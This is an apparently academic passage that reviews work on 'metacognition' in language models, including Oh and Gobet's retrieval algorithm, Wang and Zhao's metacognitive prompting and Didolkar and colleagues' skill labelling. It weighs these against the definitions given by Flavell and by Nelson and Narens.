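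The retrieval algorithm has two counters, one for evidence that the answer is in memory and one for evidence that it isn't. When there is little evidence of either kind, the system searches harder. When the positive evidence is greater it carries on, and when the negative evidence is greater it gives up. The confidence required for an answer also falls as the search drags on:

λ = λ₀ · e^(−αb),

where λ₀ is the starting threshold, *b* counts rounds of searching and failed attempts, and α sets how quickly the threshold falls. With λ₀ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.54 when *b* reaches 4, so the system would now accept an answer at 0.6 that it had rejected earlier. Nelson and Narens allowed thresholds to move, but the exponential formula is Oh and Gobet's own.

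This gives the meta level more information than the two numbers it has in the harness. The algorithm stores its judgments, strategies and results, and uses them to update its knowledge for later tasks. But its phases run one after another, so it meets the sixth condition only loosely, as MIDCA does.

Oh and Gobet report no experiment. They also leave open how a neural network would compute something like a feeling of knowing, though they suggest it could use the probabilities of its answers or purpose-built counters. They expect a benefit because Luo and others found that models starting with a poor line of reasoning lost nearly 20 per cent in performance and seldom recovered. Monitoring before the model starts might help it to choose a better method. The harness doesn't test this idea. Sonnet rates each problem in advance, but the harness doesn't use the rating to choose how to solve it.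 Adding a choice of method, a falling threshold or an option to give up, one at a time, would show whether these parts of Oh and Gobet's algorithm are useful.

### Metacognitive prompting

Language model researchers had already used the word "metacognitive" in a looser sense. Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, applied it to a prompt with five instructions: understand the text, make a preliminary judgment, critically assess that judgment, give a final answer with reasons, and state a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. The model receives all five at once. Wang and Zhao describe the method as modelled on human introspection, but cite neither Flavell nor Nelson and Narens.

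In one example, the model's task was to determine whether a question about the most beautiful beaches in the world meant the same as one about the most beautiful beach. It first identified one question as plural, then classified the two as essentially the same after reassessing them, and reported 95 per cent confidence.

Wang and Zhao tested four models, including GPT-4, on ten sets of language tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, their method improved average scores by 4.8 to 6.4 per cent relative to asking the model to think step by step. The gains were largest on legal texts. GPT-4's score for finding unfair contract terms rose from 54.7 to 64.0 on one standard measure, while its score on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 90.4 to 91.4 per cent. Wang and Zhao report the best result from several runs, which may overstate the scores of all the methods.

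The model would be monitoring its preliminary judgment, if it monitors anything here, and could exercise control by changing its answer after the critical assessment. The prompt tells the model to reassess its judgment if it is unsure, which is a rule for using monitoring in control. The experiments don't establish that the model follows this rule. It could revise its answers for reasons unrelated to its uncertainty, or do better simply because it writes more before settling on an answer. Testing this would require counting how often the model changed wrong preliminary answers and how often it changed right ones. Wang and Zhao instead describe the method's characteristic errors, some of which are changes for the worse. In one, the model correctly judged that "excite" means different things when applied to neurons and to an audience, then reasoned its way to the opposite answer and reported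 90 per cent confidence.

The stated confidence can't control the answer, because the model states it after answering. High confidence also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over all models and tasks, 32.5 per cent of responses were wrong but had a stated confidence above 75 per cent. The models were that confident in about 92 per cent of their right answers and 83 per cent of their wrong ones.

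Wang and Zhao acknowledge that the stages of their metacognitive prompting are fixed in advance and don't adapt to feedback. Bai, Cao and colleagues, in *MP*, later used the same name for a different method, meant to help models with lateral thinking. Liu and colleagues observe that papers on language models often call straightforward reflection and revision "metacognition", and that this usage only loosely matches the term's meaning in psychology.

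### Naming the skills a problem needs

In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can identify the skills it uses in mathematics. They had GPT-4 name the skill needed for each of 7,500 competition problems. It produced about 5,000 names, many too specific to be useful, so they had it merge them into 117. For a problem about the circle inside a triangle, the skill name "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation" became "understanding of triangles".

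GPT-4 first picked a skill from the list for each new problem. A program then added randomly chosen solved problems with the same label to the prompt, and GPT-4 used them as examples to solve the new one. It got 53.9 per cent right, compared with 42.2 per cent with a standard set of worked examples. Choosing examples by broad topic, such as algebra or geometry, gave 50.3 per cent, so even roughly matched examples accounted for much of the gain. The finer labels added about 3.6 points.

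The method does involve control but, as in the harness, a program outside the model carries it out. The label determines which examples the model sees, and these change how it solves the problem. The method lacks monitoring, however. GPT-4 labels the problem before starting to solve it, so the label can't carry information about how the solving is going, and a teacher could sort the same problems without knowing anything about GPT-4.

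Didolkar and colleagues also gave a weaker model, Mixtral 8x7B, examples labeled by GPT-4, and it improved too. They take this as a sign that the knowledge transfers between models. It also suggests that the labels describe mathematics more than GPT-4, although two models might solve problems in similar enough ways for one's self-knowledge to help the other. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral each produced labels, GPT-4's led to the best results. Evidence of self-knowledge would be each model gaining more from its own labels than from those of an equally capable model.

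Later work adopted both the method and the term "metacognition". *AdaptMI*, by He, Panigrahi and colleagues, describes a model's ability to predict the skills a problem needs as "popularly referred to" as its metacognition. *STAT*, a method for training a weaker student model, adds some of what the original method lacked. A stronger teacher model labels the skills, examines the student's answers, and builds a profile of the skills the student failed to apply, which is then used to shape the student's training data. If teacher and student are treated as a single system, it has two levels, along with monitoring, control and a model of the object level. But the teacher's knowledge is about another model, so calling it the teacher's metacognition stretches the term.

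### Flavell's broader sense

Didolkar and colleagues never claimed to be testing Nelson and Narens's framework, which is a good defence against the charge that they misuse the term. They write about metacognitive *knowledge*, which they define broadly enough to include the properties of information that matter for learning it. This usage belongs to an older tradition. As Oh and Gobet explain, Flavell's 1979 model divides metacognitive knowledge into knowledge about the thinker, about tasks and about strategies. A student who knows that she is slow at geometry, that proofs are harder than calculations and that drawing a diagram helps has all three kinds, even when she is not monitoring her own thinking.

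On this view, knowing that a problem calls for the properties of triangles is knowledge about a task, and knowing which worked examples will help is close to knowledge about a strategy. Neither requires two levels working at the same time or a self-model that changes during the task. Nelson and Narens also included such knowledge, in the "metacognitive library" of strategies that their student consults, but in their framework it supports a loop of monitoring and control.

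The defence covers only part of what Didolkar and colleagues claim. They also say that GPT-4 itself applies these skills, which requires evidence about how GPT-4 solves problems, and the labels don't provide that. The defence helps Wang and Zhao less, since they claim to reproduce a process of self-evaluation, and it doesn't help Cao and colleagues, who name Nelson and Narens as their source.
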